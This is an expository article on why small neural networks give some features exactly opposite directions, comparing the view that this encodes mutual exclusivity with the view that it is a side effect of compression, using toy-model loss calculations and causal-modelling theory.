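# Opposed Feature Directions in Neural Networks: Whether They Encode Mutual Exclusivity, and How Causal Graphs Should Treat Them

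## Features, opposed directions and interventions

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a series of activation vectors, with one list of numbers per layer. Each vector is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, often describe these vectors in terms of *features*. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French. In many networks, a feature seems to have its own direction in the space, and the activation vector moves along that direction when the feature is present.

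Sometimes two features have exactly opposite directions. This often happens in small networks that must fit many features into few dimensions. When both features are present at full strength, their contributions cancel, and the later parts of the network recover neither. The opposed directions may represent the fact that the features exclude each other, or they may be a side effect of compression. They also make it harder to draw a causal graph of the network, because such graphs usually assume that an experimenter could set each variable separately.

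### Features, directions and interference

"Feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three candidates: any function of the input, any property that a human would understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind, because the first would include blends such as "cat plus car" and the second would exclude properties that nobody understands yet.

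The *feature direction* is the vector that the network adds to its activations when the feature is present. If the features have values x₁, x₂, … and directions w₁, w₂, …, the activation vector is

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real activations approximately have this form. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) states it for properties such as "is written in French". Determining whether a text is in French can take any amount of nonlinear computation, as only the last step has to be linear.

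A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than m features, some of its feature directions overlap, and the features are in *superposition*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows Prieto and colleagues in also requiring that some decoder can recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. Without this requirement, any set of overlapping vectors would count as superposition.

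The function by which a later part of the network recovers a feature's value is a *readout*. The simplest one takes the dot product of h with the feature's own direction:

wᵢ · h = |wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ

The first term is the signal. The sum is the *interference*, the effect of other active features on this feature's reading. Positive interference raises the reading and negative interference lowers it. Two features whose directions are exact opposites form an *antipodal pair*. If their directions have length 1, each feature lowers the other's reading by its own full value, which is the most negative interference possible between directions of that length.

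### The toy model of 2022

Most of what researchers know about antipodal pairs goes back to the toy model that Elhage and colleagues built to show superposition in a network whose true features the experimenter knows in advance. The input is a vector x with n entries, each standing for the value of one feature. A sampler sets each entry to zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise draws it uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

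h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. The decoder uses the same matrix transposed, so each feature's readout points along its own direction. The bias b adds one adjustable number per feature, and the ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the experimenter assigns to each feature:

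L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

When exactly one feature is active, the ReLU prevents negative interference from causing errors. The interference pushes the readings of the absent features below zero, and the ReLU resets them to zero, which is their correct value. Positive interference produces false readings unless a negative bias offsets it. When Elhage and colleagues left out the ReLU, the network learned the m most important features and ignored the rest, no matter how sparse the data was.

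With the ReLU in place, the result depended on sparsity. For five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that with dense data the network gave the two most important features a dimension each. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features formed two antipodal pairs and the network dropped the fifth. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon. In a larger run, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, each feature took up half a dimension on average over a wide range of sparsities, as it would in antipodal pairs. The features in that run were statistically independent, so the network opposed features that were not mutually exclusive.

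Training can make the directions almost exactly opposite. In the toy network that *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines, two of the pairs have cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999, where −1 means exactly opposite.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features, one dimension, W = [1, −1] and b = 0. The code is a single number, h = x₁ − x₂, and the readouts are x′₁ = ReLU(h) and x′₂ = ReLU(−h). If each feature is absent (0) or fully present (1), there are four *joint states*, that is, assignments of values to both features.

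| Joint state (x₁, x₂) | Code h | Readout (x′₁, x′₂) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | correct |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | correct |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | correct |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | both features missed |

The antipodal solution gives the same code when both features are active as when neither is, which Elhage and colleagues described as "losing the ability to represent [1,1]". They compared it with W = [1, 0] and W = [0, 1], which each keep one feature and discard the other. Which of the three solutions has the lowest loss depends on how sparse the features are and how much each one matters, and this calculation is central to the compression account.

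No decoder can distinguish the last row, (1, 1), from (0, 0), because h is 0 in both. The choice of decoder does affect accuracy on the other rows. Shi and colleagues analyzed two features that are each present independently with probability p. The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p², and it recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder recovers half, whatever p is. A linear probe (a simple regression that predicts a feature from the activations) could therefore score poorly on a feature that the network recovers almost perfectly.

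When both features are active with unequal values, they cancel only partly. If the first feature has the value 0.9 and the second 0.4, then h = 0.5, and the readout is 0.5 for the first feature, a little over half its true value, and 0 for the second. The network keeps only the difference between the two values, so adding equal amounts to both leaves h unchanged. The inputs (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.1), for example, have the same code. A joint state with unequal values therefore produces a nonzero h, but a single weaker feature on its own would produce the same h.

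The same holds in a wider layer if w₂ = −w₁. The two directions then lie on one line, and the activations depend on x₁ and x₂ only through x₁ − x₂.

With b = 0, the two readouts can never both be positive, since h and −h cannot both exceed zero. With b = 0.2 for each feature, they can, because h = 0 gives the readout (0.2, 0.2). But the empty input also has h = 0, so this network would output 0.2 for both features when neither is present. Sparse data contain many empty inputs, and the loss on them penalises positive biases.

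### Exclusion in the world, in the data and in the readout

Features that occur together less often than expected by chance are *anticorrelated*, and features that never occur together are *mutually exclusive*. "Never" is ambiguous, though, and the claim that the network cannot read both features as present is easily mistaken for the claim that the two cannot both be present.

Some properties exclude each other in the world. For example, a whole number cannot be both even and odd. Whether two properties exclude each other can depend on how they are defined. A bilingual contract can be both "in French" and "in German", but it cannot be "entirely in French" and also in German.

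Other properties could occur together but never do in the training data. A collection of photographs may contain no picture of a camel beside a snowplough, although someone could take one. Properties that exclude each other in the world will not occur together in the data, labelling errors aside. But a combination's absence from the data does not show that it is impossible, and a network trained only on those photographs has no examples from which to learn the difference between impossible combinations and missing ones. Elhage and colleagues imitated exclusion in the data directly, with a sampler that lets at most one feature in a set be active at a time. Their results with such sets are the main support for the view that opposed directions encode exclusivity.

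Exclusion in the readout means that no value of h makes both x′₁ and x′₂ positive, which is a property of W, b and the ReLU. It can occur without either of the other two kinds of exclusion. For example, two independent features that are each present in 5% of inputs occur together in 0.25% of them, but a network may still store them as an antipodal pair. Exclusion in the readout can also be absent when the other two kinds hold. If two mutually exclusive features each have their own dimension, some value of h produces the readout (1, 1), even though no possible input contains both features.

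An experiment by Prieto and colleagues shows how much the readout can vary when the data stay the same. They trained ReLU autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild their input as the toy model does, on twelve features whose correlations form a cycle, like those of the months of the year. The feature directions formed a circle with fewer than six hidden dimensions, antipodal pairs with six to ten, and a mutually perpendicular set with twelve. An antipodal pair is therefore direct evidence of exclusion in the readout, but claims about exclusion in the data or the world need further support.

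### Variables, equations and interventions

The other half of the subject comes from causal modelling. A *causal variable* is a quantity with a range of possible values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example, with variables for the gas level (0 to 3), the igniter (pressed or not), the flame (0 to 3) and how well the meat is cooked. A *structural equation* gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes, as in

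Flame = Gas level × Igniter

In a structural equation, the effect is on the left and its causes are on the right. The equation cannot be reversed, because intervening on the effect does not change its causes. Putting out a flame, for example, does not shut off the gas. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable on the right to the variable on the left.

An *intervention* sets a variable's value from outside and overrides its usual causes. For example, someone might produce a low flame by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. To represent this, the modeller replaces the equation for the flame with Flame = 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. If the gas was on high and the meat was on the grill, the gas level stays at 3, but the meat comes out rare instead of well done.

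Standard causal models allow interventions on several variables at once, in any combination of values. One reason is that each equation is supposed to describe a separate mechanism, which one can disrupt without disturbing the others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl takes this view in his account of interventions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out. If this view is right, replacing two equations is no more problematic than replacing one, and the replacements cannot conflict.

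The meaning of the arrows in a causal graph also depends on which combinations of values make sense. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* gives the usual definition: X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while other interventions hold all the remaining variables fixed at some values. Checking for an arrow therefore means setting every variable in the model except Y. If a combination of values makes no sense, a check that uses it makes no sense either.

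Whether the assumption holds depends on which variables the modeller chooses. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, show how it fails with cholesterol. Suppose a model has variables for LDL, HDL and total cholesterol, where the total is the sum of the other two. A standard model permits an intervention that sets LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, but 120 and 70 make 190. Arithmetic rules out this combination, rather than any causal process, so the restriction is a *non-causal constraint*.

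Philosophers usually respond with rules about what may count as a variable. McDonald explains that the values of a single variable must be mutually exclusive, and that different variables must represent logically and metaphysically independent things, so that no intervention represents an impossibility. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, adds that the effect of X on Y is undefined when the two are logically related. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, argues more generally that some choices of variables serve causal analysis better than others. One demanding criterion, independent fixability, requires that every variable can take any of its values whatever values the others have.

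### Opposed features as causal variables

Interpretability researchers have adopted this framework. A common method, described in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), is to propose a simple causal model and check whether a network implements it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) treats both the network and the hypothesis about it as causal models, so that an intervention on one can correspond to an intervention on the other.

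In the two-feature network, a graph that contains only x₁, x₂, h and the two outputs poses no problem, because a researcher can feed in (1, 1), set h to any number or overwrite either output. The problem arises when the graph also includes a variable for each feature as the hidden layer represents it, F₁ = ReLU(h) and F₂ = ReLU(−h). Both variables are functions of h. A graph that treats them as separate on-off variables has four settings, but h can encode only three of them. If a researcher tries to switch both features on by adding both feature directions to an empty activation, the added values are 1 and −1, which leaves h at 0, the code for "neither".

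One question is whether opposed directions represent the fact that two features exclude each other, or only result from an efficient way to store features that rarely occur together. The other is whether a causal graph should merge two variables that the network cannot set independently, or keep both and include the restriction in the causal model.

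## The view that opposed directions encode mutual exclusivity

On this view, a network gives two features opposite directions because they are mutually exclusive, and the geometry represents that fact. The existence of antipodal pairs is weak evidence either way, since independent features form them too. Which features are paired with each other is better evidence.

### Anticorrelated and correlated sets

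Elhage and colleagues built artificial data in which they controlled which features occur together. For an anticorrelated set, the sampler leaves the whole set at zero with probability S and otherwise activates one member at random. Features from different sets can still occur together. For a correlated set, the sampler either sets every feature to zero or activates them all, giving each its own value. Fur, ears and eyes in animal photographs are a rough real-world equivalent.

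They trained several small models on each kind of data, with two hidden dimensions so that they could plot the feature directions in a plane. With two anticorrelated pairs of features, the features in each pair ended up in opposite directions. With two correlated pairs, the features in each pair ended up at right angles. Three correlated pairs were too many for that arrangement, and the features in each pair ended up side by side.

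Suppose two features share one dimension. An opposed code keeps their difference, x₁ − x₂, while a side-by-side code keeps their average. If the features are mutually exclusive, one of the two values is always zero, so the difference determines both and the opposed code makes no error. The side-by-side code assigns half the active value to each feature, and its squared error, summed over both features, averages 1/6 when one is active. If the features always occur together, the side-by-side code does better, with an average error of 1/12. The opposed code then has an average error of 1/3 because the two values partly cancel.

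Elhage and colleagues also saw a more extreme version of the side-by-side arrangement. As they made correlated pairs more frequent, the models stopped representing the two features in a pair separately and stored only their sum, scaled to unit length. The antipodal code, by contrast, discards the sum. In both cases, the network drops the combination that matters less for reconstructing the data.

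Which features end up opposed is the most informative part of the result. Four features can form two opposed pairs in three ways, and only one of these gives each mutually exclusive pair its own axis. If the network opposed features merely because they were rare, that arrangement would be no more likely than the other two.

But opposed pairs tend to be features that seldom coincide, and strict exclusion is only the extreme case. In another run, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with three hidden dimensions on two sets of three correlated features. The model often arranged the six features as the corners of an octahedron, which form three opposed pairs, and each pair joined features from different sets. Features from different sets were independent, so they sometimes occurred together, though less often than features from the same set. Prieto and colleagues found a similar pattern in cyclic,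 month-like features, where opposed features were anticorrelated.

### Exclusive features that are not rare

Most toy experiments use sparse features, even when the features are also exclusive, so it is hard to tell which property produces the opposed directions. A later experiment with the same ReLU model used exclusive features that were common. It again had two sets of two features and two hidden dimensions, but every input contained exactly one feature from each set, with all four combinations equally likely, so each feature was active in half of the inputs. In one version the two active features always had the same value, and in another their values were independent.

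The networks still stored each exclusive set as an antipodal pair. The researchers were surprised that the networks used superposition, because they expected it only with sparse features. The result is much less surprising given the calculation above, which shows that two exclusive pairs fit into two dimensions without loss, however common the features are.

The experiment doesn't quite show that exclusivity produces opposed directions without help from rarity, because independent features that are each present in half of the inputs might also be opposed. For independent features that are either on or off, Shi and colleagues calculated that the antipodal code beats keeping one feature and dropping the other only when each is present less than half the time, with a tie at one half. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the antipodal code is still slightly ahead at that frequency,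 with an average error of about 0.083, against 0.104 for a code that drops one feature and always outputs its mean. Two equally common exclusive features can't each be present more than half the time, so no experiment of this design could make them common enough to rule out a contribution from rarity.

Exclusivity clearly removes the error and determines which features are paired as opposites. If the network had opposed features from different sets, they would have partly cancelled in two of the four combinations, and the average error would have been 1/6 instead of zero, assuming independent values.

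The experiment was mainly meant to test sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Researchers often use these dictionaries to look for feature directions in larger models. The autoencoders mostly missed the four original directions and learned the diagonals between them, each of which stands for a combination such as "first feature of set one with first feature of set two". When three quarters of the inputs contained a single feature, more autoencoders found the original directions, but not reliably.

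The diagonals also form opposed pairs, and the opposed combinations exclude each other. However, "first with first" and "first with second" can't both describe one input either, and their diagonals are at right angles. Opposite directions may be a sign of exclusivity, but two properties can exclude each other without having opposite directions.

### Nine readable patterns out of sixteen

With two exclusive pairs, the match between geometry and data can be exact. Let x₁ and x₂ exclude each other, and let x₃ and x₄ do the same. Give them the directions

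w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1, 0), w₃ = (0, 1), w₄ = (0, −1)

and give every readout a small negative bias of −0.1. The hidden activation has two coordinates, h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₃ − x₄, and the readouts are

x′₁ = ReLU(h₁ − 0.1), x′₂ = ReLU(−h₁ − 0.1)

x′₃ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.1), x′₄ = ReLU(−h₂ − 0.1)

A feature counts as "on" when its readout is positive. Each coordinate then has three zones, so the plane has nine regions.

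| | h₁ below −0.1 | h₁ from −0.1 to 0.1 | h₁ above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **h₂ above 0.1** | x₂ and x₃ | x₃ | x₁ and x₃ |
| **h₂ from −0.1 to 0.1** | x₂ | none | x₁ |
| **h₂ below −0.1** | x₂ and x₄ | x₄ | x₁ and x₄ |

Four on/off features have sixteen possible patterns. The seven missing from the table are those that contain both x₁ and x₂, or both x₃ and x₄. In the anticorrelated data of Elhage and colleagues, at most one feature in each set is active, which gives three states per set and nine permitted patterns in all. These are exactly the nine patterns that can be read from the plane. Every point in the plane reads as one of them, including points that no input would produce, so noise can turn a reading of x₁ into "neither" or even into x₂ but never into "both".

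Any two perpendicular antipodal pairs would give nine patterns, but these nine match the permitted patterns because of how the features are paired. If x₁ were opposite x₃ and x₂ opposite x₄, the network could still produce nine patterns, but two of them would be forbidden (x₁ with x₂, and x₃ with x₄), and two permitted patterns would be unreadable.

The constraint depends on the bias as well as on the opposed directions. With the negative bias, at most one feature of each pair can be on, and neither is on when the coordinate falls in a band around 0. With a bias of zero, that band shrinks to the single value 0, so nearly every activation reads as exactly one feature of each pair. That suits data in which one member of each pair is always present. A positive bias would let both members be on. The small negative bias has the drawback of lowering every reading by 0.1, which hides any feature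 weaker than that.

### Representations that share a constraint with their subject

The idea that a representation can have the same constraints as the thing it represents is much older than work on superposition. In 1978, the psychologist Stephen Palmer distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic representations. As Dirlich, Freksa and Furbach (1983) summarise the distinction in *A Central Problem In Representing Human Knowledge In Artificial Systems*, a representation is *intrinsic* when the representing relation has the same inherent constraints as the relation it represents, and *extrinsic* when the representing relation has an arbitrary structure but the represented relation does not.

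In *Qualitative Geometric Reasoning*, Lindsay compares written statements with drawings. A system of written statements can assert both that point D is below point C and that D is above C, so it needs a separate rule to exclude the combination. A drawing needs no such rule, because no one can place D both above and below C on the page. Lindsay notes that a medium with built-in constraints suits fewer subjects.

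An antipodal pair looks like an intrinsic representation of exclusivity. A number can't be both above 0.1 and below −0.1, just as a text can't be both entirely in French and entirely in German. A network that gave the two languages perpendicular directions could enforce the same exclusion only extrinsically, through an additional mechanism such as a connection in a later layer that suppresses the German reading when the French reading is high.

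*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the intrinsic arrangement. A standard sparse autoencoder allows only nonnegative activations, so it needs two dictionary entries for an exclusive antipodal pair. The sign-aware version uses one entry for the pair, and the sign of its activation indicates which feature is present, so the entry cannot represent both features at once.

Work on diagrams has developed the same idea. Barwise and Shimojima (1995), in *Surrogate reasoning*, use the term "free ride" for one way in which the constraints on a diagram or other external aid can replace part of a person's reasoning. If a person draws circle A inside circle B and circle B inside circle C, the drawing already shows A inside C. Similarly, once the antipodal network's activation is far enough along the French direction, the reading of German is zero, so no later step has to infer "not German"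 from "French".

A medium can also impose constraints that its subject lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (2001) gives an example of four sets drawn as circles. Every three of the sets can have a member in common without all four having one. But by a theorem of geometry, if every three of four convex regions in a plane, such as circles, overlap, then all four overlap, so the drawing shows a member common to all four sets even if none exists. Atsushi Shimojima's "constraint hypothesis", which the same entry quotes, holds that much of the difference in how well representations support inference comes from how well their constraints match those of their subject.

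Antipodal pairs of independent features are mismatches of this kind, so anyone who applies the intrinsic account to a pair has to show that its two features exclude each other.

Even a perfect match in structure may not be enough for one thing to represent another. The two faces of a coin exclude each other as strictly as "entirely in French" and "entirely in German", but a coin on a desk doesn't represent the language of anything. Philosophers who discuss structural representation, the idea that a representation works by sharing structure with its subject, have long worried that shared structure is too easy to find. *Understanding Structural Representations* (Artiga, 2026) distinguishes several versions of the idea and argues that none of them clearly keeps representation from becoming trivial. The view about opposed directions therefore needs some further link between the exclusion and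 the network. People seem to be looking for this link when they ask whether a network opposes two features "deliberately".

### What "deliberately" could mean

There are at least two ways to make the word precise, and they call for different evidence.

On the *selection* reading, training favours the opposed directions because the features exclude each other. This means that if the two features had often occurred together, training would have produced a different arrangement. Exclusive features never trigger the errors that an opposed pair can cause, so there is no pressure in training to move the directions out of opposition.

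If opposed directions encode mutual exclusivity, two features' directions should become less opposed when the features occur together more often, even if each feature's frequency and values stay fixed. Retraining the network with x₁ excluding x₃ instead of x₂ should also put x₁ opposite x₃. The anticorrelated and correlated sets come close to the first test, and their results fit the prediction.

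However, the selection reading explains only part of the geometry. The opposed pairs that Prieto and colleagues reported disappeared once there were enough dimensions for every feature to have its own. So exclusivity can explain why x₁ is opposite x₂ rather than x₃, but a shortage of dimensions has to explain why the directions overlap at all. Also, only two features can be exactly opposite each other, so larger sets of mutually exclusive features need some other arrangement.

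On the *use* reading, later computation relies on the exclusion. Suppose a language model has French and German at opposite ends of an axis, and a later neuron takes its input from that axis, raising the probability of French words and lowering that of German ones. Evidence for French then counts against German without a second connection. This works only while the model doesn't need to treat both languages as present.

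If opposed directions encode mutual exclusivity, pushing the activations towards French should suppress the model's response to German, even when the input contains good evidence of German. A researcher could also give each language its own dimension and adjust the later weights so that neither readout affects the other. If the model relied on the opposition, this change should make it worse at ambiguous texts, where both features are partly active and the model has to settle on one. If the opposition was only a way to store both features in one dimension, performance should stay the same or improve.

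Either reading can be true without the other. Training might oppose two features because they exclude each other, while the later layers read each one through its own threshold and would work equally well with perpendicular directions. Or two rare, independent features might end up opposed to save space, and the later layers might then learn to use the sign. The toy experiments bear almost entirely on selection, because their networks have only one decoding step after the hidden layer, and that step just reconstructs the input, leaving little computation that could use the exclusion.

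Neither the selection reading nor the use reading requires a network to have a plan. If "deliberately" implies one, it is a bad choice of word, because networks have no intentions. Biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood, and part of what they mean is that hearts persist because pumping helped earlier animals. The selection reading makes a similar claim about training, and the use reading is a claim about cause and effect inside the finished network. Experiments can show either one to be false.

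This reply doesn't answer a more careful version of the objection, which is that something can take advantage of a fact without representing it. A hallway might have a single hook for a raincoat and a sun hat because the owner never needs to hang up both. The hook takes advantage of that fact but doesn't represent anything about the weather. An antipodal pair that satisfies only the selection reading could likewise take advantage of exclusivity without representing it. The use reading matters more to the claim that opposed directions *encode* exclusivity, because it requires some later part of the network to treat the presence of one feature as evidence that the other is absent.

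## The view that opposed directions are a by-product of compression

A network with too few dimensions will represent some inputs inaccurately. Opposed directions confine these errors to inputs that contain both features, and if such inputs are rare, the errors add little to the loss. On this account, a network can give two features opposed directions because they rarely occur together, even if they are not mutually exclusive.

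### Why the ReLU makes negative interference free

Elhage and colleagues split the toy model's loss according to how many features are active. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability p, which is 1 − S in the earlier notation. With five features and p = 0.05, about 77% of inputs have no active features, 20% have one and 2% have more than one. Inputs with no active features add no loss unless a bias is positive, so inputs with one active feature matter most when the data are sparse.

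If only feature i is active, with value x, the activation vector is xwᵢ. When all features are equally important, the loss on such inputs is L₁ = A + F, where

A = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ (x − ReLU(|wᵢ|²x + bᵢ))² dx

F = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ∫₀¹ ReLU((wⱼ · wᵢ)x + bⱼ)² dx

A is the error on the active feature, and F is the error from false readings of absent features. If every direction has length 1 and every bias is 0, the active feature's readout is exactly x, so A is zero. Each integral in F is then (wⱼ · wᵢ)²/3 if the dot product is positive. If the dot product is negative, the ReLU outputs zero for every x, so the integral is zero, even for exactly opposite directions. Without the ReLU, the integral would be (wⱼ · wᵢ)²/3 for either sign, and opposite directions would add as much error as identical ones.

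In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid all positive interference, and reaching 2m requires m mutually orthogonal antipodal pairs. So a network that fits in as many features as it can without errors on single-feature inputs will form antipodal pairs, whatever the features are.

This reasoning fits the run with 400 independent features and 30 dimensions, in which each represented feature took up half a dimension over a wide range of sparsities. Elhage and colleagues calculated that figure by dividing the number of dimensions by the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions. A represented feature has a length of about 1 and a dropped one about 0, so the sum is roughly the number of represented features. At half a dimension per feature, the network represents about 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs and drops the other 340, although nothing in the data marks any two features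 as opposites. When features were even sparser, the network arranged them in shapes such as pentagons, which fit more features into each dimension but cause some positive interference.

### What it costs to lose the joint state

Inputs with two active features determine whether opposing them is worthwhile. Take two independent features in one dimension, each active with probability p and, when active, uniform between 0 and 1. The antipodal code W = [1, −1] with zero bias makes errors only when both are active. If the larger value is u and the smaller is v, the readout is u − v for the stronger feature and 0 for the weaker one. Both readings are too low by v, so the squared error is 2v². The average of v² is 1/6 for two uniform values, which makes the average error 1/3. Both features are active with probability p², so

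cost of the antipodal code = p²/3

The network could instead keep one feature and drop the other. The best constant output for the dropped feature is its mean, p/2, and the remaining error is its variance:

cost of dropping one feature = p/3 − p²/4

The antipodal code has a lower loss than dropping a feature when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 0.1, its loss is about 0.003, compared with 0.031 for dropping a feature.

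These figures are for two fixed codes, and training can find codes slightly better than either. For example, making both opposed directions about 6% longer raises the threshold to about 58%. For features that are simply on or off, the threshold is lower. Shi and colleagues derived a threshold of one half by assuming that the network outputs 0 for the dropped feature. If it outputs the mean instead, the antipodal code is better only when p is below 1/3.

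Importance matters as well as frequency. If errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first, with I no greater than 1, the antipodal code is cheaper when

p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

For a second feature one tenth as important as the first, p has to be below 0.16. Elhage and colleagues trained ten models for each setting of importance and sparsity, and found sharp boundaries between the settings where models dropped the extra feature and those where they opposed it.

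This reasoning also applies to features that aren't independent. If both are active with probability q, the antipodal code has a loss of q/3. Exclusive features have q = 0, so the loss is zero at any density. For features that often occur together, the main alternative is the side-by-side code, which has a loss of p/3 − q/4. The antipodal code has the lower loss when q is below 4p/7, meaning that when one feature is present, the other is present less than about 57% of the time.

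This condition is weak. Two features that are each present in 10% of inputs could occur together in 5% of them, five times as often as chance, and the antipodal code would still have the lowest loss of the three. So if a network has only one dimension for two features, opposite directions don't even show that the features are anticorrelated.

With more features, the loss also depends on which features are paired. If the pairs are at right angles to one another, the total loss is the sum of their q/3 terms, so it is lowest when the opposed features seldom coincide. The anticorrelated sets show this pattern. The selection reading and the compression account therefore make the same prediction about those experiments, but the compression account does not require the geometry to encode anything.

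A similar trade-off appears in much larger networks. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model on 10,000 independent features, of which about 50 were active at a time. In narrow networks, some features were represented and the rest had directions of almost zero length, although all of them had the same statistics. Wider networks represented more features, and the width needed to represent every feature grew roughly in proportion to the number active at a time. The loss from dropped features also grew in proportion to that number, while the loss from represented features grew roughly with its square, because interference with an active feature requires another active feature.

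However, the theory that Guo and colleagues fitted to these networks treats the overlaps between directions as random, without antipodal pairs, and it matches the trained networks' losses well. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, random directions typically have cosines of about ±0.03. If compressing independent features mostly produces small overlaps in wide layers, a cosine close to −1 in such a layer needs another explanation, and mutual exclusivity is one candidate.

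### Exclusive features at other angles

When a network has enough dimensions for all its features, exclusive features don't need opposite directions. In a two-dimensional example with zero bias, two features have directions of length 1. If the angle between them is from 90° to 180°, their dot product is zero or negative, so when only one feature is active, its readout is exact and the other's is zero. Exclusive features are never active together, so their loss is zero at every angle in this range. Independent features are sometimes active together, so their loss is zero only at 90°.

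| Angle between directions | Average loss, independent features | Average loss, exclusive features |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | p/6 | p/6 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | p²/8 | 0 |
| 180° | p²/3 | 0 |

Mutually exclusive features can therefore have opposed directions, but they don't have to. Once their directions are at least 90° apart, moving them further apart does not reduce the loss. A penalty on large weights would not change this, because it depends on the lengths of the directions and not on the angle between them. The final angle then depends on the initial weights and other details of training.

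Features can also share neurons without a shortage of dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Random initial weights could still put several features on the same neuron, and regularisation or noise could keep them there. This result doesn't concern opposite directions in particular.

With less room, exclusive features can tolerate positive interference too. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, distinguish between two situations:

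- *Alternating interference* arises when one feature is present and the network has to recognise that the other is absent.
- *Simultaneous interference* arises when both features are present and the network has to recognise both, rather than reading one of them at double strength.

If two rare features are independent and each is active with probability p, alternating interference can arise with probability of about 2p and simultaneous interference with probability p². The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to p, so making features rarer reduces the harm from simultaneous interference relative to that benefit, but not the harm from alternating interference. Gurnee and colleagues infer from this that the harm from simultaneous interference mostly determines whether a network uses superposition. Mutually exclusive features avoid that harm because they are never active together.

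The ReLU removes alternating interference between the two features in an antipodal pair. Features whose directions are less than 90° apart still interfere in this way, but a network can remove the interference with a negative bias if the features are mutually exclusive and binary. Gurnee and colleagues show how to do this for any number of such features by spacing them evenly around a circle in two dimensions.

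With 12 features, for example, neighbours are 30° apart. If each direction has a length of about 2.73, the dot product is 7.46 for the active feature, 6.46 for each neighbour, and less for every other feature. A bias of −6.46 leaves a readout of 1 for the active feature and 0 for the rest. Each feature excludes the other eleven but is opposite only one of them. More features require longer directions, with a length of 22.5 for 100 features. The method also fails for graded values, because the bias would reduce the readout of a feature at half strength to 0.

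Accepting some positive interference can lower the loss even when features take graded values. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied the case where every input contains exactly one active feature. With six features in two dimensions, a pentagon that drops the sixth feature has a loss of 0.069, while a hexagon that represents all six has a loss of 0.048. Two perpendicular antipodal pairs would avoid positive interference but drop two features, giving a loss of about 0.1.

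All 15 pairs of features in the hexagon are mutually exclusive, but only three pairs point in opposite directions, and six are 60° apart. Chen and colleagues also found that training tended to stay at a simpler, higher-loss arrangement before jumping to a lower-loss one. The angle between two mutually exclusive features can therefore depend on how long training lasts.

### Other losses, other geometries

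The asymmetry between positive and negative interference depends on penalising false readings of absent features. Roe and Goldstein removed that penalty in *Alternative Models of Superposition*. Their network had 100 features, two hidden dimensions and no ReLU. Each training example contained one target feature with a value between 0 and 1, and other features appeared at random with values of at most 0.1. The loss counted only the error on the target. For an input with one active feature, this amounts to keeping A and deleting F.

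The network gave all 100 features a direction in the plane. Roe and Goldstein fed in each feature alone and checked whether the output for that feature was the largest. It was for 31 of the 100 features in a run where more than 99% of training examples contained some interference. With sparser interference, they could fairly easily get more than 50 right. The original linear model, whose loss covered every output, never represented more features than it had dimensions.

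Several commenters objected that ignoring absent features makes the task unrealistically easy. The formula for A supports them, because if only one feature is ever active, any set of directions of length 1 has zero loss under the new rule, even if all 100 directions are identical. The small extra features add some pressure to spread the directions out, but the loss still doesn't directly penalise false readings. Roe and Goldstein agreed that the experiment works because the loss counts only the target, though they thought real networks might have effective ways of handling a lot of interference. The experiment is good evidence that the geometry depends on the loss, but much weaker evidence about what real networks do.

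Whether a network uses superposition can also depend on the power to which the loss raises each error. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network with 50 ReLU neurons that must apply ReLU to each of 100 inputs. Training with squared error finds the naive solution, which ignores half of the inputs, while training with the fourth power of the error finds a solution that uses superposition. Ignoring an input produces large errors, and the fourth power gives these more weight relative to small errors than squaring does.

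The activation function also matters. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in a comment on Elhage and colleagues' work that the boundaries between dropping a feature and using superposition look quite different with other activation functions.

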